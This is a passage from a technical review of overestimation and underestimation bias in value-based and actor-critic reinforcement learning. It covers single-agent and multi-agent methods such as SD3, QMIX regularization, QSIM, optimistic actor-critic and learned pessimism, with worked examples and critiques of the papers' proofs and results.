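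If each estimate averages N rewards with variance s², this setting becomes β = ΔN/s², so β grows in proportion to N, and more slowly when rewards are noisier. Fox and colleagues used a schedule of the same form, β = kt after t updates, and chose k from short trial runs. Their operator differs from the Boltzmann average, so the calculation supports their schedule only loosely.

They tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with random slips, in 100 runs of 250,000 updates each. They chose a k of 0.001 when each step had a fixed cost, 0.0001 when the cost had a standard deviation of 2, and 0.00005 when it had a standard deviation of 4, so the final β was 250, 25 and 12.5, respectively. In both noisy versions, G-learning had the smallest bias, the most accurate values and the best policy of all the methods compared, including double Q-learning. Averaging over all actions also beat Q-learning at first,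 but its lack of preference for good actions later limited it.

G-learning and Q-learning behaved differently even when the task itself had no randomness. In a grid beside a cliff, Q-learning soon learned the shortest route along the edge and then fell off when it explored. G-learning kept away from the edge early in training, because a policy near the cliff has to rule out the downward move, and G-learning heavily penalizes doing so.

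### From hard to soft

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* proposes the reverse schedule for actor-critic methods. Its method, annealed Q-learning, starts near the maximum and moves towards the ordinary on-policy target. Training on the maximum speeds up learning because the critic can improve before the actor does. The on-policy target uses the actor's own actions, so the critic's improvement depends on the actor improving first, but the target doesn't favor overestimated values by taking a maximum.

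No algorithm can list every continuous action, so the method trains the critic on an expectile of its usual targets. Hwang and Hong used a level of 0.01 to get a deliberately low value. Annealed Q-learning starts with a level close to 1, which gives nearly the maximum, and lowers it steadily to 0.5, which gives the mean.

The two schedules rest on different assumptions about noise. G-learning stores its values in a table, where noise fades with experience, so taking the maximum becomes safer. In Annealed Q-learning, a neural network's noise may persist, and taking the maximum late in training would then keep adding bias when the policy has little left to gain. Annealed Q-learning also suggests that early overestimation can help exploration.

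These are the average scores on ten simulated locomotion tasks after 3 million steps:

| Base algorithm | Original | With annealing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 492.7 | 740.3 | 50% |
| SAC | 657.9 | 746.1 | 13% |

These are large gains, but the method may do less well in tasks with more randomness. Lucky outcomes raise an upper expectile, just as better actions do. If the delivery robot always picks the heavy parcel, which earns 20 or 0 with equal probability, the expectile at level 0.9 is 18, while the average reward is 10. This error disappears only as the level approaches 0.5. Even then, the actor can exploit the critic's errors, as it does in the original algorithms.

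### Softmax targets for continuous actions

Pan and colleagues estimate the Boltzmann average from 50 actions, each sampled by adding noise to the target actor's action. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped to ±0.5. The algorithm divides each action's weight by its probability of being drawn, so that frequently sampled actions do not count extra.

Their first algorithm, SD2, uses this average in DDPG's target. If the actor's action is the best one nearby according to the critic, an average over its neighbours can only lower the target. On Hopper and Walker2d, SD2 overestimated less than DDPG and earned more reward.

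Doing the same to one of TD3's critics before taking the minimum would worsen TD3's underestimation. SD3 instead takes the lower of two critics' estimates for each sampled action, then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones. It had a smaller bias than TD3 on both robots.

Pan and colleagues also claim to prove that SD3's target is never below TD3's on average. Their proof assumes that the β = 0 case equals TD3's average over its noise. But SD3 divides by the sampling probability, so the β = 0 case is an equal-weight average over the whole ±0.5 range. Around the false peak at a = 1 in the earlier example, that average is −0.90, while the average over TD3's noise is −0.68. The proof therefore does not establish the claim in general, though the measurements support it on two tasks.

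SD3 beat TD3 on the benchmark tasks and beat SAC on most of them, though SD3 and SAC performed similarly on Humanoid. Using 50 samples instead of one took 3.28% more time. On HalfCheetah, a version that gave all 50 samples equal weight performed far worse, so the softmax weighting mattered more than the extra samples. SD3 also has two actors. Giving TD3 a second actor improved its results, but it still performed worse than SD3.

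Besides lowering bias, the softmax target may make the actor easier to train. In a small task, a car starts at position 8 on a line from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 1 per step near position 9 or 2 per step near position 1. Even with ample exploration, DDPG could learn to drive left past the better reward until it hit the wall. Small changes to the actor barely changed the critic's output there, so the actor had almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax target removed this flat region, and SD2 learned to stop at the better reward.

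The main difficulty is again choosing β. Pan and colleagues used 0.001 for Ant, 0.1 for Walker2d and 500 for Swimmer. Part of this range reflects the size of the rewards, because if every reward is multiplied by 10, β must be ten times smaller to keep the weights the same.

### What soft actor-critic's randomness does

SAC trains its actor towards a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. Such a policy gives a narrow peak little weight unless the peak is very high. In the earlier example, a search for the highest value always picks the false peak at a = 1. The softer policy puts only about 7% of its probability on that peak at α = 1, but about 90% at α = 0.1.

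SAC's actual policy for continuous actions is a normal distribution, which can't match these probabilities exactly. But if the distribution is wide, most of its actions miss a narrow peak, much as most noisy actions do in TD3's target smoothing.

Randomness reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, because the policy still chooses actions with high estimated values more often. SAC therefore also takes the lower of two critics' estimates. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* compared versions with one and two critics on the Atari games *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pacman*. The estimates were above the measured values with one critic and below them with two. The single-critic version nevertheless scored much better in these games.

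The protection can also fade during training. In *Asterix*, the policy's entropy fell quickly and its choices became almost deterministic while its values were still poor. The critic's target includes the entropy bonus, so a sudden fall in entropy also shifts that target. The paper proposes penalising the actor for moving its entropy too far from that of the policy that collected the data.

### Log-barrier Q-learning

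Another alternative drops the usual squared error between an estimate and its target. The optimal action values are the lowest numbers for which every Q(s,a) is at least the expected reward plus the discounted average value of any next action. Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, turn this into a loss for each transition and each possible next action a′:

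Q(s,a) − η ln( Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,a′) )

The first term pushes the estimate down. The second, called a *log barrier*, grows without limit as the estimate falls towards r + γQ(s′,a′). A small η lets the estimate come close to this value.

With the loss, DQN learned faster in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and performed about as well as usual in other small tasks. DDPG improved markedly on Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, though not on Hopper. Lee and colleagues conjecture that minimising the values counteracts overestimation. This is plausible because the method has no frozen target network, so training can directly lower an overestimated next-state value.

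However, the formula does not soften the maximum. If the next-state estimates stay fixed at 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, the reward is 0, γ is close to 1 and η = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a value of about 0.84, slightly above the highest estimate. In the tabular case, even the exact solution exceeds the optimal values by an amount proportional to η.

Random outcomes cause a larger error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they bias the sampled loss, because the barrier applies to each outcome instead of their average. Taken literally, this loss would give the heavy parcel a value just above 20, its highest possible reward, although the parcel earns only 10 on average.

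## Large action sets and teams of agents

The more actions a maximum covers, the more likely it is to select a large positive error, and a team of agents has far more actions than any of its members. Suppose five delivery robots share a reward and each has 10 actions. A *joint action* specifies one action for each robot, so the team has 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions.

If the joint actions have independent normal errors, the upper bound √(2 ln n) on the expected maximum rises from 2.15 standard deviations for one robot to 4.80 for five, a factor of √5. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this bound to argue that overestimation grows with the square root of the number of agents. The expected maximum grows faster than the bound over this range, but only because normal errors have no upper limit. The table gives all values in standard deviations of the error.

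| Agents | Joint actions | Upper bound, normal errors | Expected maximum, normal errors | Expected maximum, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.80 | 4.38 | 1.73 |

*Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with value estimates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Their average maximum approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. But with 10 actions per agent, that average is already 0.91 for a single agent, so adding agents can raise it by less than 0.1.

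The independence assumption is also doubtful. A network trained on a few thousand episodes can't have 100,000 independent errors in each state, and it will usually give similar estimates to two joint actions that differ only in what the fifth robot does. The upper bound holds without independence, but the actual bias can be far below the bound when errors are correlated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum for five robots would be 2.19 instead of 4.38.

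### One term per agent

Comparing 100,000 joint actions at every step is slow, and each robot may see only its own surroundings when it acts. *Value factorization* deals with both problems by building the joint value from one term per agent. The simplest version, VDN, adds the terms:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁,a₁) + Q₂(o₂,a₂) + … + Q_N(o_N,a_N)

where oᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. Each agent maximizes its own term, and together their choices maximize the sum. Five robots therefore need only 50 estimates.

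Suppose the joint value is the sum of five agents' value estimates, and each agent chooses among ten equally good actions. If each estimate has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, each agent's maximum is too high by 1.54σ on average. The maximum of the sum is the sum of the five maxima, so the joint value is too high by 5 × 1.54σ = 7.7σ on average.

Each joint action's error has a standard deviation of √5σ, or 2.24σ. If 100,000 joint actions had independent errors of that size, the excess would be 2.24 × 4.38σ = 9.8σ. Factorization reduces this excess by about a fifth, because joint actions that share four choices also share four errors.

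Overestimation grows in proportion to the number of agents if σ stays the same. But if the team's return grows at the same rate, overestimation relative to the return does not change.

### What a mixing network can add

QMIX replaces the sum with a *mixing network*, f_s, whose weights depend on the state:

Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Q_N), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Because the weights are non-negative, raising one agent's term never lowers the joint value, so each agent can still maximize its own term. The network can represent relationships that a plain sum cannot, such as one robot's choice mattering more when another has already picked up a parcel.

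The mixing network can also amplify errors. If its slope ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ is 3 for every agent, an excess of 7.7σ in the sum becomes about 23σ in the joint value. The inflated value then enters the targets, and training can fit those targets by making the slopes even steeper.

The shape of the function has a smaller effect. The mixing network that Pan and colleagues used has one hidden layer with ELU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative x into eˣ − 1. ELU is convex, so with non-negative weights the whole network is convex in the agents' terms. By Jensen's inequality, noise in those terms then raises the joint value on average, even when no maximum is taken. For example, ELU turns errors of +1 and −1 into 1 and −0.63, which average 0.18. Training on actual joint values can correct this for actions that appear in the data.

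### Runaway values in QMIX

Pan and colleagues trained QMIX on a predator-prey task in which three slow predators must cooperate to catch a faster prey. QMIX's value estimates grew without bound and its performance collapsed, even though it used Double DQN's target. The slopes of the mixing network rose continuously during training.

They then tried two indirect remedies, which failed both separately and together. Clipping each agent's term slowed its growth, but the slopes kept rising. Penalizing steep slopes held them down early in training, but the agents' terms grew instead.

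However, Pan and colleagues' test of clipping was weak because they took the lower of the current and target networks' estimates instead of training a second critic. As in Double DQN, those two networks share most of their lasting errors.

Overestimation in teams has causes other than factorization. VDN's estimates grew more slowly than QMIX's but were still much too high. Pan and colleagues also measured overestimation in MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG that doesn't factorize values.

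### Two centralized critics

In MADDPG, each agent has an actor that sees only that agent's observations and a *centralized critic* that sees everyone's observations and actions during training. Ackermann, Gabler and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, gave each agent a second centralized critic. In their algorithm, MATD3, the target for agent i is

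rᵢ + γ min( Q′ᵢ,₁(x′,a₁′,…,a_N′), Q′ᵢ,₂(x′,a₁′,…,a_N′) )

where x′ is the full next state and each next action comes from that agent's target actor, with added noise. MATD3 also delays actor updates, as TD3 does.

"Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics" compares value estimates with actual returns on a cooperative navigation task, averaged over five runs. MADDPG overestimated its returns, especially early in training. It did not do so in every run, but when it did, the final policy was significantly worse. MATD3, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates, underestimated its returns but achieved higher returns than MADDPG.

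In 20 trials per task, MATD3 learned navigation faster, though both algorithms finished at a similar level. It did significantly better on a cooperative communication task and won three of four competitive tasks, losing the one in which a team must send messages that an adversary can't decode. Ackermann and colleagues blame this loss on the delayed actor updates, which they say stop the team from changing its code quickly. They did not test the second critic separately from the other changes, so its share of the gains is unclear.

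They also varied the number of agents and found no significant difference in relative overestimation. The square-root argument is about a maximum over all joint actions, whereas MADDPG's actors take small gradient steps, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it suggests that the number of joint actions is a poor predictor of an actor-critic method's bias.

### Tying estimates to actual returns

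The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose for QMIX, called regularized softmax or RES, penalizes joint estimates that differ from the return the team earned in the stored episode. Its loss is

(Q_tot − y)² + λ(Q_tot − R)²

where y is the usual target with a softened maximum, R is the discounted return from that point, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Apart from a change in learning rate, this is the same as using the target (y + λR)/(1 + λ).

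With λ = 0.05, the setting for predator-prey, the actual return makes up less than 5% of each target. That is enough to have a large effect, because every later target contains it too. If the maximum adds an excess of c at every step, the bias settles at

γc/(1 + λ − γ)

For γ = 0.99, this is 16.5c, compared with 99c without the penalty.

The disadvantage is that R comes from an older policy that was also exploring. If a task never ends and the stored returns are lower than the current policy's by d, the same calculation gives estimates that are too low by λd/(1 + λ − γ), or 0.83d. Pan and colleagues found that a large λ slowed learning and a small one failed to prevent the collapse. They tuned λ separately for each particle task.

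The penalty alone stopped the runaway growth but left some overestimation, so the method also replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann average. This average covers only the greedy joint action and the joint actions that differ from it in one agent's choice. For five agents with 10 actions each, that leaves 46 joint actions instead of 100,000. Training on predator-prey took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.8 for QMIX and 10.7 for the average over all joint actions.

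The small set also gave better results than the full one. Pan and colleagues prove that the two averages converge as the inverse temperature β grows, but the proof guarantees almost nothing at the β = 0.05 they used on this task. Their more convincing explanation is that joint actions close to the greedy one appear more often in the data, so their estimates are more reliable.

However, averaging over these neighbours can't remove much of the excess in the additive example. Each neighbour keeps the greedy choices of four agents, so even an equally weighted average is still about 6σ too high, compared with 7.7σ without averaging. This fits Pan and colleagues' ablation, in which the penalty was critical for stability and the softmax mainly made learning more efficient.

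### Weighting actions by similarity

QSIM averages over the same neighbours but weights each one by how similar its effects are to those of the greedy action. A Boltzmann average gives an overrated neighbour extra weight because its estimate is high.

To measure similarity, it trains an encoder to represent each agent's action in a way that helps predict the team's next observations. It then calculates the cosine similarity S between the greedy action and each alternative, ignores alternatives with negative S, and weights the remaining actions in proportion to exp(3S). The greedy action has S = 1, so it gets about 20 times the weight of an action with S = 0.

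Suppose an agent's greedy action has a value of 10, and two alternatives, with similarities to it of 0.5 and 0, have values of 9 and 4. The weights are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the weighted average is 9.6. In the printed formula, the weights add up to 1 for each agent, which would make the target for a team of five about five times too large. The proof that QSIM's target never exceeds the greedy target assumes that the weights add up to 1 across the whole team, so they presumably need to be divided by the number of agents.

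Li and colleagues tested QSIM on battles in the game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. The table gives median win rates in percent over five runs.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | RES | QSIM with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 95.8 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 89.0 | 93.8 | 77.9 | 97.5 |
| 2c vs 64zg | 60.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| 3s5z | 76.9 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 96.5 |
| 8m vs 9m | 91.5 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
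| 10m vs 11m | 93.8 | 76.0 | 16.5 | 97.9 |
| MMM2 | 3.1 | 38.3 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 23.1 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 57.1 |

QSIM had the highest win rate of nine methods on every map except the last, where RIIT reached 65.6%. RES did worse than QMIX on four maps, although Pan and colleagues had reported consistent gains on the four maps in their main comparison. RES is sensitive to λ, so the other maps may have needed different values.

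QSIM's estimates were also closer to actual returns than QMIX's on the maps where Li and colleagues measured them. A version that weighted all neighbours equally scored between QMIX and QSIM, so part of the gain came from averaging and part from the similarity weights. The extra computation added 0.3% to training time.

QSIM sets the target too low when the greedy action really is much better than the alternatives. If an agent has nine alternatives with zero similarity, each worse by Δ, the target is too low by 0.31Δ. At γ = 0.99, bootstrapping can increase this error to about 31Δ. QSIM also relies on actions having consistent effects. Its lead over QMIX was smaller on a newer version of the benchmark, which randomizes unit types and starting positions.

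### Shortlisting actions for one agent

A single agent can also have a very large action set, as in a recommender system that chooses from thousands of items. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li and colleagues propose action-intersection double Q-learning for such tasks. The algorithm links two value tables, A and B, through a shortlist of actions, although the abstract describes two value functions that share some of their data. To update A, the algorithm takes the K actions with the highest values in A at the next state, then uses B's highest value among them in the target. With K = 1, this is double Q-learning. When K equals the number of actions, B is used both to select the action and to value it, as in Q-learning.

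One test used a task with a single state, where every action earned a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The discount factor was 0.95. All true values were 0, so the highest estimate, averaged here over 1,000 runs, equals the bias.

| Method | 40 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | −40.2 | −53.5 |
| K = 2 | −20.1 | −34.9 |
| K = 4 | −2.4 | −14.9 |
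| K = 5 | +3.9 | −8.0 |
| K = 6 | +8.1 | −0.6 |
| K = 8 | +15.3 | +7.9 |
| Q-learning | +32.8 | +39.6 |

The large negative values for double Q-learning are surprising, because the double estimator is unbiased when all actions are equally good. They probably arose because the learner mostly took the greedy action, so it seldom retried actions whose estimates were low by chance. Van Hasselt's roulette example avoided this problem by updating every action in each trial.

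Increasing K moves the bias steadily from negative to positive, but the best K depends on the number of actions. K must also be a whole number, so the bias can only be adjusted in steps. Li and colleagues prove that some K gives zero bias, but their proof assumes that K can take any value.

They also tested a deep version on six small games, after multiplying the number of actions by 20 or 40. They report the score for the best K in each game, which favours their method. In *Asterix*, for example, the method scored 8.60 with K = 3 but 0.98 with K = 2. The best of eight rival methods scored 5.61. Even so, a fixed K of 8 beat the best rival in all six games, though sometimes narrowly. They ran the rival methods with the recommended settings, which may not have suited such large action sets.

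### Maximizing over a random subset

*Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini, 2024) takes the maximum over about log(n) randomly chosen actions instead of all n, or about 7 when there are 1,000 actions. If all 1,000 actions are equally good and their value estimates have independent normal errors, this reduces the expected overestimation from 3.24 to 1.35 standard deviations of the error.

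The main purpose is speed. On a pendulum task with 1,000 actions, a step took 0.003 seconds instead of 0.18. On HalfCheetah with 4,096 actions, 100,000 steps took about 2 hours instead of 17. The sampled version of DQN reached the best possible return on the pendulum in fewer steps than ordinary DQN, and results on HalfCheetah were similar.

A random sample of 7 from 1,000 actions includes the best one only 0.7% of the time. In the earlier one-state task, where one action earns 1 and the others earn 0, taking the maximum over such a sample gives the state a value of 0.7 instead of 100 when γ = 0.99. Fourati and colleagues prove that the method converges, but to the optimal values of a task in which only a random subset of actions is available at each step.

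The method therefore adds a memory of the agent's recent actions. If the highest-rated action in a state stays the same, the method should find it after about n/log(n) tries, or 143 in this example, and then keep it. But the memory also keeps an action that ranks first because its estimate is too high, so it can bring the overestimation back.

Fourati and colleagues credit some of their gains to lower overestimation, but they compared the sampled maximum with the exact maximum, not with actual returns. The ratio of the sampled maximum to the exact one quickly approached 1 on both tasks, so sampling probably did little to lower the targets later in training. They also suggest that the random subsets improve exploration, which could explain the faster learning on the pendulum even if bias did not change.

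## When optimism helps and when pessimism hurts

An agent tries the actions it overestimates, and trying them may reveal something better than its current choice. Some researchers therefore doubt that all positive bias should be removed. Their argument depends on whether new experience corrects the overestimates.

### Optimism that experience removes

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* deliberately adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions tried less often. In the storeroom, the delivery robot has averaged a reward of 5 over four tries of the heavy parcel, and avoids it because the light parcel earns 6. Suppose the robot has delivered the light parcel 100 times and gives each action a bonus of 10/√N after N tries. The heavy parcel then scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the light one 6 + 1 = 7, so the robot goes back to the heavy parcel and can discover that it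 is worth 10.

If the heavy parcel really earned only 5 on average, the bonus would do limited damage. The parcel's score would typically fall to 7 after 25 tries. The robot would then return to the light parcel, having lost about 21 in reward.

Inflation from bootstrapping may never correct itself. In the corridor example, the estimates settled 3.3 too high because every update added more overestimation. Driving down the corridor more often does not help if the errors stay just as large. The inflation is greatest where estimates are noisy and actions are nearly equal in value, which is not necessarily where the robot has explored least.

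When values are stored in a table, maximization bias can act as an accidental exploration bonus because it fades as data accumulate.

### The same bias in a good region and a bad one

Lan and colleagues use a variant of the textbook two-state task to show that this accidental bonus can help or harm. The eight actions in state B give rewards drawn uniformly from within 1 of the same mean, which is +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other. Going right earns 0, so going left to B is better in the first version and worse in the second.

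After one try of each action in B, the highest reward exceeds the mean by an average of 7/9, or about 0.78, in both versions.

| Mean reward in B | Better direction | Average highest reward after one try each | Fastest learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Left | 0.88 | Q-learning |
| −0.1 | Right | 0.68 | Double Q-learning |

With a mean of +0.1, double Q-learning settled on a worse policy, while Maxmin Q-learning moved towards the optimal one with every number of critics tested, from two to eight. With a mean of −0.1, every method eventually found the optimal policy.

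The difference probably arises because the two kinds of mistake produce different amounts of data. The agent explored with ε = 0.1, so if it wrongly prefers left, it goes left in 95% of episodes and soon sees how poor the rewards are. If it wrongly prefers right, it goes left in only 5% of episodes and is slow to discover its mistake.

Overestimation bias draws the agent to B because the rewards there are random, whether they are good or bad on average. The agent can't tell from the bias alone which version of the example it faces, so the example does not show that overestimation is a good way to explore.

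### Pessimistic underexploration

Training an actor on the lower of two critics' estimates can reduce exploration. The actor avoids actions for which the critics' estimates differ, so it doesn't collect the data that would resolve the difference. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call this *pessimistic underexploration* in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*.

Suppose critic 1 values action a at 10 − (a − 1)² and critic 2 values it at 10 − (a + 1)².

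| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9.19 | 8.79 | 8.79 | 9.19 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The lower of the two estimates is highest at action 0, although neither critic's own estimate peaks there. If critic 1 is right, the actor gets 9 when it could get 10. As its policy narrows around 0, nearly all its new data come from actions where the critics' estimates already agree.

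SAC's entropy bonus keeps the policy from narrowing completely. But SAC samples its actions from a normal distribution, so it explores equally in both directions from the mean. Ciosek and colleagues consider this wasteful, because an actor that moves in small steps has usually already explored the direction it just came from.

### Exploring with the higher estimate

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic or OAC, uses a separate policy to collect data. The actor and critics still train on the lower estimate. Before each action, OAC calculates an optimistic estimate, the critics' average plus a multiple of their disagreement, and shifts the actor's mean action μ_T in the direction that raises it:

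μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here g is the gradient of the optimistic estimate at μ_T, Σ is the covariance of the actor's policy, and δ limits how far the exploration policy may differ from the actor's. With a single action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations, however steep the estimate is.

Suppose the actor's mean is 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.3, and δ = 0.5. If OAC uses the higher of the two estimates, it explores around 0.4, where critic 1 predicts 9.64 and critic 2 predicts 8.04. If critic 1 is right, the new data raise critic 2's estimates there, and the peak of the lower estimate moves right. If critic 2 is right, the new data lower critic 1's estimates, and the peak moves left. Either way, the actor gets closer to the best action.

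The optimistic estimate never enters a target. If it is too high, the agent wastes some actions, but the error does not spread to earlier states, as it would if the target used the estimate.

OAC was the most sample-efficient algorithm on the simulated humanoid when it appeared, and it ran as fast as SAC. However, its remedy for underexploration weakens as the problem gets worse. In the formula, the exploration policy has the same standard deviation as the actor, although the paper's introduction attributes the width of exploration to the optimistic estimate. If the actor's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the shift in the example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.01. OAC therefore still depends on the entropy bonus to keep the policy wide.

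### Adjustable pessimism

Both the lower and the higher estimate are special cases of

Q_β(s,a) = mean − β × spread

where the mean and standard deviation (spread) are those of the critics' estimates for that action. If two critics predict 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the spread is 2. Then β = 1 gives the minimum, 10, β = 0 gives the mean, and β = −1 gives the maximum, 14. Other values give finer control, such as 11 for β = 0.5. With more critics, β = 1 is no longer the minimum. For predictions of 10, 12 and 14 it gives 10.4.

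In *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024) show that subtracting β times the critics' spread from the target can give exactly right values everywhere only if the critics agree completely or β shrinks to zero during training. Even slight disagreement matters because the subtraction recurs at every step. With β = 1, a constant spread of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, otherwise accurate critics underestimate values by 0.99 × 0.1/0.01 = 9.9. The critics never fully agreed in the paper's experiments.

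But if the mean is too high, subtracting part of the spread can bring it closer to the true value. The best β therefore depends on the task and the stage of training, and several algorithms adjust it as they learn.

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (TOP; Moskovitz et al., 2021) chooses β with a *bandit*, a simple learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and favours those that have produced higher rewards. The options are a few values of β, such as 0 and 1, and the reward is the episode's return. TOP does not need to estimate the critics' bias, but the bandit can't choose a β that is not on its list, and it becomes less effective as the list grows.

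*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) introduces Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), which compares the critics' estimates for stored actions with their targets. GPL raises β if the targets are higher on average and reduces it if they are lower. For example, suppose the reward is 0, γ is close to 1, the current estimate is 11, and the two critics value the next action at 10 and 14. With β = 1 the target is 10, so GPL lowers β. At β = 0.5 the target matches the estimate.

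GPL has two weaknesses. The critics have trained on the same stored transitions, so the estimates may match their targets on those transitions even if they are wrong elsewhere. GPL also changes β by the same amount whether the critics' spread is 2 or 0.1, although β hardly affects the target when the spread is 0.1.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan propose *Validation Pessimism Learning* (VPL), which addresses both problems. VPL sets aside a small share of transitions that never train the actor or the critics, and chooses β to minimise the squared difference between estimates and targets on those transitions. For the same difference, it changes β 20 times as much when the spread is 2 as when it is 0.1.

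Neither method has access to the true values, so both can miss an error that the estimates and targets share. If every estimate is too high by 5 and γ = 0.99, the targets are too high by 4.95. The targets are then 0.05 below the estimates and look slightly too low, so both methods would reduce β when they should increase it. Both methods assume that the critics are accurate for stored actions, which is more plausible than assuming they are accurate for actions an actor has chosen to maximize the critics' output.

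GPL's paper also proposes *pessimism annealing*, which makes the actor more optimistic early in training. The actor trains with β − λ in place of β, and λ decays over time. With β = 1 and λ = 1.5, the actor values an action at the mean plus half the spread, or 13 in the example with predictions of 10 and 14. When λ reaches zero, the value returns to 10. OAC doesn't use optimism to train the actor.

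Nauman and colleagues tested VPL on 20 simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. It scored 48% higher than a SAC baseline with the usual minimum at two updates per step, and 27% higher at 16 updates per step, where all the algorithms also periodically reset their networks. VPL also outperformed TOP and GPL. Setting aside about 3% of the transitions gave most of the benefit. Losing the set-aside data for training did not affect performance by the end of training unless the share was as high as half, but it could hurt in runs shorter than about 250,000 steps.

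The same paper shows why no fixed β suits every task. A pessimistic algorithm was clearly better on Humanoid, and an optimistic one on Hopper.

### Removing the minimum in Atari games

The clearest example of higher bias going with higher scores comes from *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*. On *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pacman*, the single-critic version overestimated its returns but far outscored the version that used the minimum of its critics' estimates. The paper's explanation for the lower scores is that taking the minimum made exploration pessimistic, a problem that should be worst when rewards are rare.

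This evidence is limited because it comes from only three runs per game, of 2 million steps on *Frostbite* and 5 million on *Ms. Pacman*. The paper's own method, which averages the two critics and adds two stabilising changes, was also tested for longer on 20 games. After 10 million steps, its mean score was 220% of the human level, compared with 151% for the version that uses the minimum of the two critics. It scored higher than that version on 14 games, tied on one and scored lower on five.

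Both demonstration games were among the five losses. The version with the minimum scored slightly higher on *Ms. Pacman*, at 3,221 against 3,176, and far higher on *Frostbite*, at 4,806 against 646. Optimism may have helped early and stopped helping later, but the paper also describes a separate 10-million-step comparison on *Frostbite* in which averaging the critics scored much higher. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so its *Frostbite* results are weak evidence for either optimism or pessimism.

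### Does bias predict performance?

The study of more than 60 actor-critic designs by Nauman and colleagues is a broader test. They started from SAC and combined three kinds of modification:

| Aim | Options |
|---|---|
| Reduce overestimation | None, lower of two critics, TOP, GPL |
| Limit overfitting | None, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay |
| Preserve plasticity | None, periodic resets, a different activation function, a different optimiser |

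Networks can lose *plasticity*, their ability to keep learning, during long training, and resetting all their parameters restores it. The options give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues ran each design ten times on each of 14 tasks, at both 2 and 16 updates per step, for a total of nearly 18,000 runs.

Adding a method for reducing overestimation generally worsened the performance of designs that already limited overfitting or preserved plasticity. TOP was a partial exception because it did well on the DeepMind Control tasks, which are mostly locomotion. GPL was the least reliable of the three methods. The study did not include VPL.

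Taking the lower of two critics' estimates was effective for locomotion in DeepMind Control but considerably reduced performance on MetaWorld, a set of tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. It also reduced performance on two DeepMind Control tasks, a running quadruped and a hopping robot, and other modifications made up for the loss only on the quadruped task.

Nauman and colleagues then ranked the runs by return and by several measures of training problems. Apart from two tasks with a simulated dog, overestimation had the strongest correlation with return, with higher overestimation accompanying lower returns. Overestimation was highest on the dog tasks, but the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better there, and very large gradients accompanied low returns. They suggest that overestimation becomes a good predictor only after more basic problems, such as lost plasticity,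 are under control.

Overfitting, measured as the critic's error on unseen data divided by its error on training data, was associated with higher returns on some tasks and lower returns on others. A larger share of inactive units in the network, one sign of lost plasticity, was usually associated with lower returns, especially in DeepMind Control.

The correlation between overestimation and return is partly built into the measurement, because the bias is the estimate minus the return. If two critics both predict 50 and their policies earn 40 and 10, the worse policy has the larger bias. The modifications also change several things at once. Resets, for example, are meant to restore plasticity, but they reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. A design can therefore have lower bias and higher returns without the lower bias causing the higher returns.

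On most MetaWorld tasks, the successful runs formed two groups, one with overestimates and one with underestimates of similar size. This suggests that the sign of the bias mattered little in those tasks.

The results apply mainly to agents that directly receive measurements such as a robot's joint positions. In a small test that used camera images instead, with three runs per task, layer normalisation lowered the score on *Acrobot Swingup* from 173 to 88 but raised it on *Hopper Hop* from 75 to 116.

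### Large critics with optimistic exploration

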